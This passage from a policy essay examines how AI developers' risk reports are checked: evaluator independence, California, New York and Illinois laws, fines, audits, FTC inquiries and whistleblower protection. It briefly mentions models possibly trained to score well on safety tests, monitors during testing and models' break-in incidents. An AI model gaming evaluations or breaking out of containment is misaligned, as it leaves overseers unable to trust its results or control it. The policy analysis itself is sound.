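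Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how well they explained who chose and paid the evaluators. The average was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2. Three reports gave minimal information and the other 17, including three of METR's own, gave none. METR's November 2026 report is a clear improvement, as it gives details of payment, redactions and the job offer.

Standards like these depend on testers knowing what to measure. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when the danger is that people lose control of AI. Companies don't make standard claims about this danger that anyone could confirm or refute, and they may have trained their models to do well on the available tests. Cotra thinks the evidence itself should be public, because standards can't develop if everyone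 has to rely on an evaluator's private judgement. This is a good argument against relying on METR's conclusions while most of the evidence behind them is secret, but a weaker one against checking simpler facts, such as whether a monitor was switched on during a test.

### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on how the largest AI developers report risk. The dates and duties in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), except for the Illinois audits, which come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

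| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to those in California and New York | Every year from 2028 |

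California's law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars in damage, from one incident. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception doesn't protect a leader who hid what he knew, but it can protect one who believed his own reassurances if he shows that a sensible person could have believed them too. He might be able to show this if the people around him were also optimistic.

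The fines are small. They can reach $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. In the misreporting rule, a fine this size adds almost nothing to *L*, the loss from being caught. Being found to have broken the law would cost a company much more through lost customers and private lawsuits.

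Even very large penalties may not make a company's reports more accurate. Moody's and Standard & Poor's together paid more than $2 billion to settle government claims that they had inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, and both renewed their commitment to accurate ratings. In the loans they studied, Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies then became more willing to downgrade clients, who were still paying them.

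Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits, which could matter more than any fine because an auditor raises the chance that a false report will be exposed. But if developers hire and pay their own auditors, Illinois will be relying on the arrangement that produced the false readings in Gujarat. Random rechecks by the state would improve the audits at little cost, at least for facts that can be checked twice.

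Reporting deadlines help most with incidents, because it is easier to establish that an incident happened than how dangerous a model is. A company has to report a break-in even if its chief executive is hopeful, ashamed or worried about the share price. But the deadline starts only once the company recognises what has happened, and Anthropic took about three months to discover its models' first break-in.

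Consumer law is older and applies to more kinds of claims. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive marketing anywhere in the United States. In 2023 it began investigating whether OpenAI had harmed consumers through unfair or deceptive practices, including false statements ChatGPT made about real people. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions. Both actions were requests for information, and neither established that a company had misled anyone.

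California's lawsuit over OpenAI's safety claims goes further, since it asks a court to impose penalties and order changes. The suit is only a few weeks old, and its allegations are unproven. A case like this can also force a company to hand over internal messages, but they would arrive years after the report they concern, too late to help anyone who relied on it.

### Protecting staff who report problems

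Employees often know first that a report is wrong. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed more of them than auditors or the financial regulator did. Of the employees who were named, 82% said that they lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly as a result.

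Rewarding whistleblowers seems to help. Employees brought 41% of fraud cases to light in health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers, compared with 14% where no such reward was available. Frauds in health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't reward them. A developer may not punish staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues at the company. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report problems internally, and must pass the reports to the company's directors.

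Outside evaluators aren't on the list of people staff can report to. An employee who raises a concern with METR, even one whose job is to work with METR, would have to look for protection elsewhere. This gap matters more now that both Anthropic and OpenAI have evaluators inside the building. The dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed shows how unclear the limits can be. A company could close the gap itself by stating in writing what staff may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish them for it.

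Protecting staff who speak up works best against deliberate concealment, because it depends on someone knowing the truth and being afraid to tell it. It can also help when a leader is too optimistic or too attached to a decision, as long as some of the staff are not. Staff also need leaders who understand their warnings, and OpenAI's leaders did not understand the warning they received before the attack on Hugging Face.
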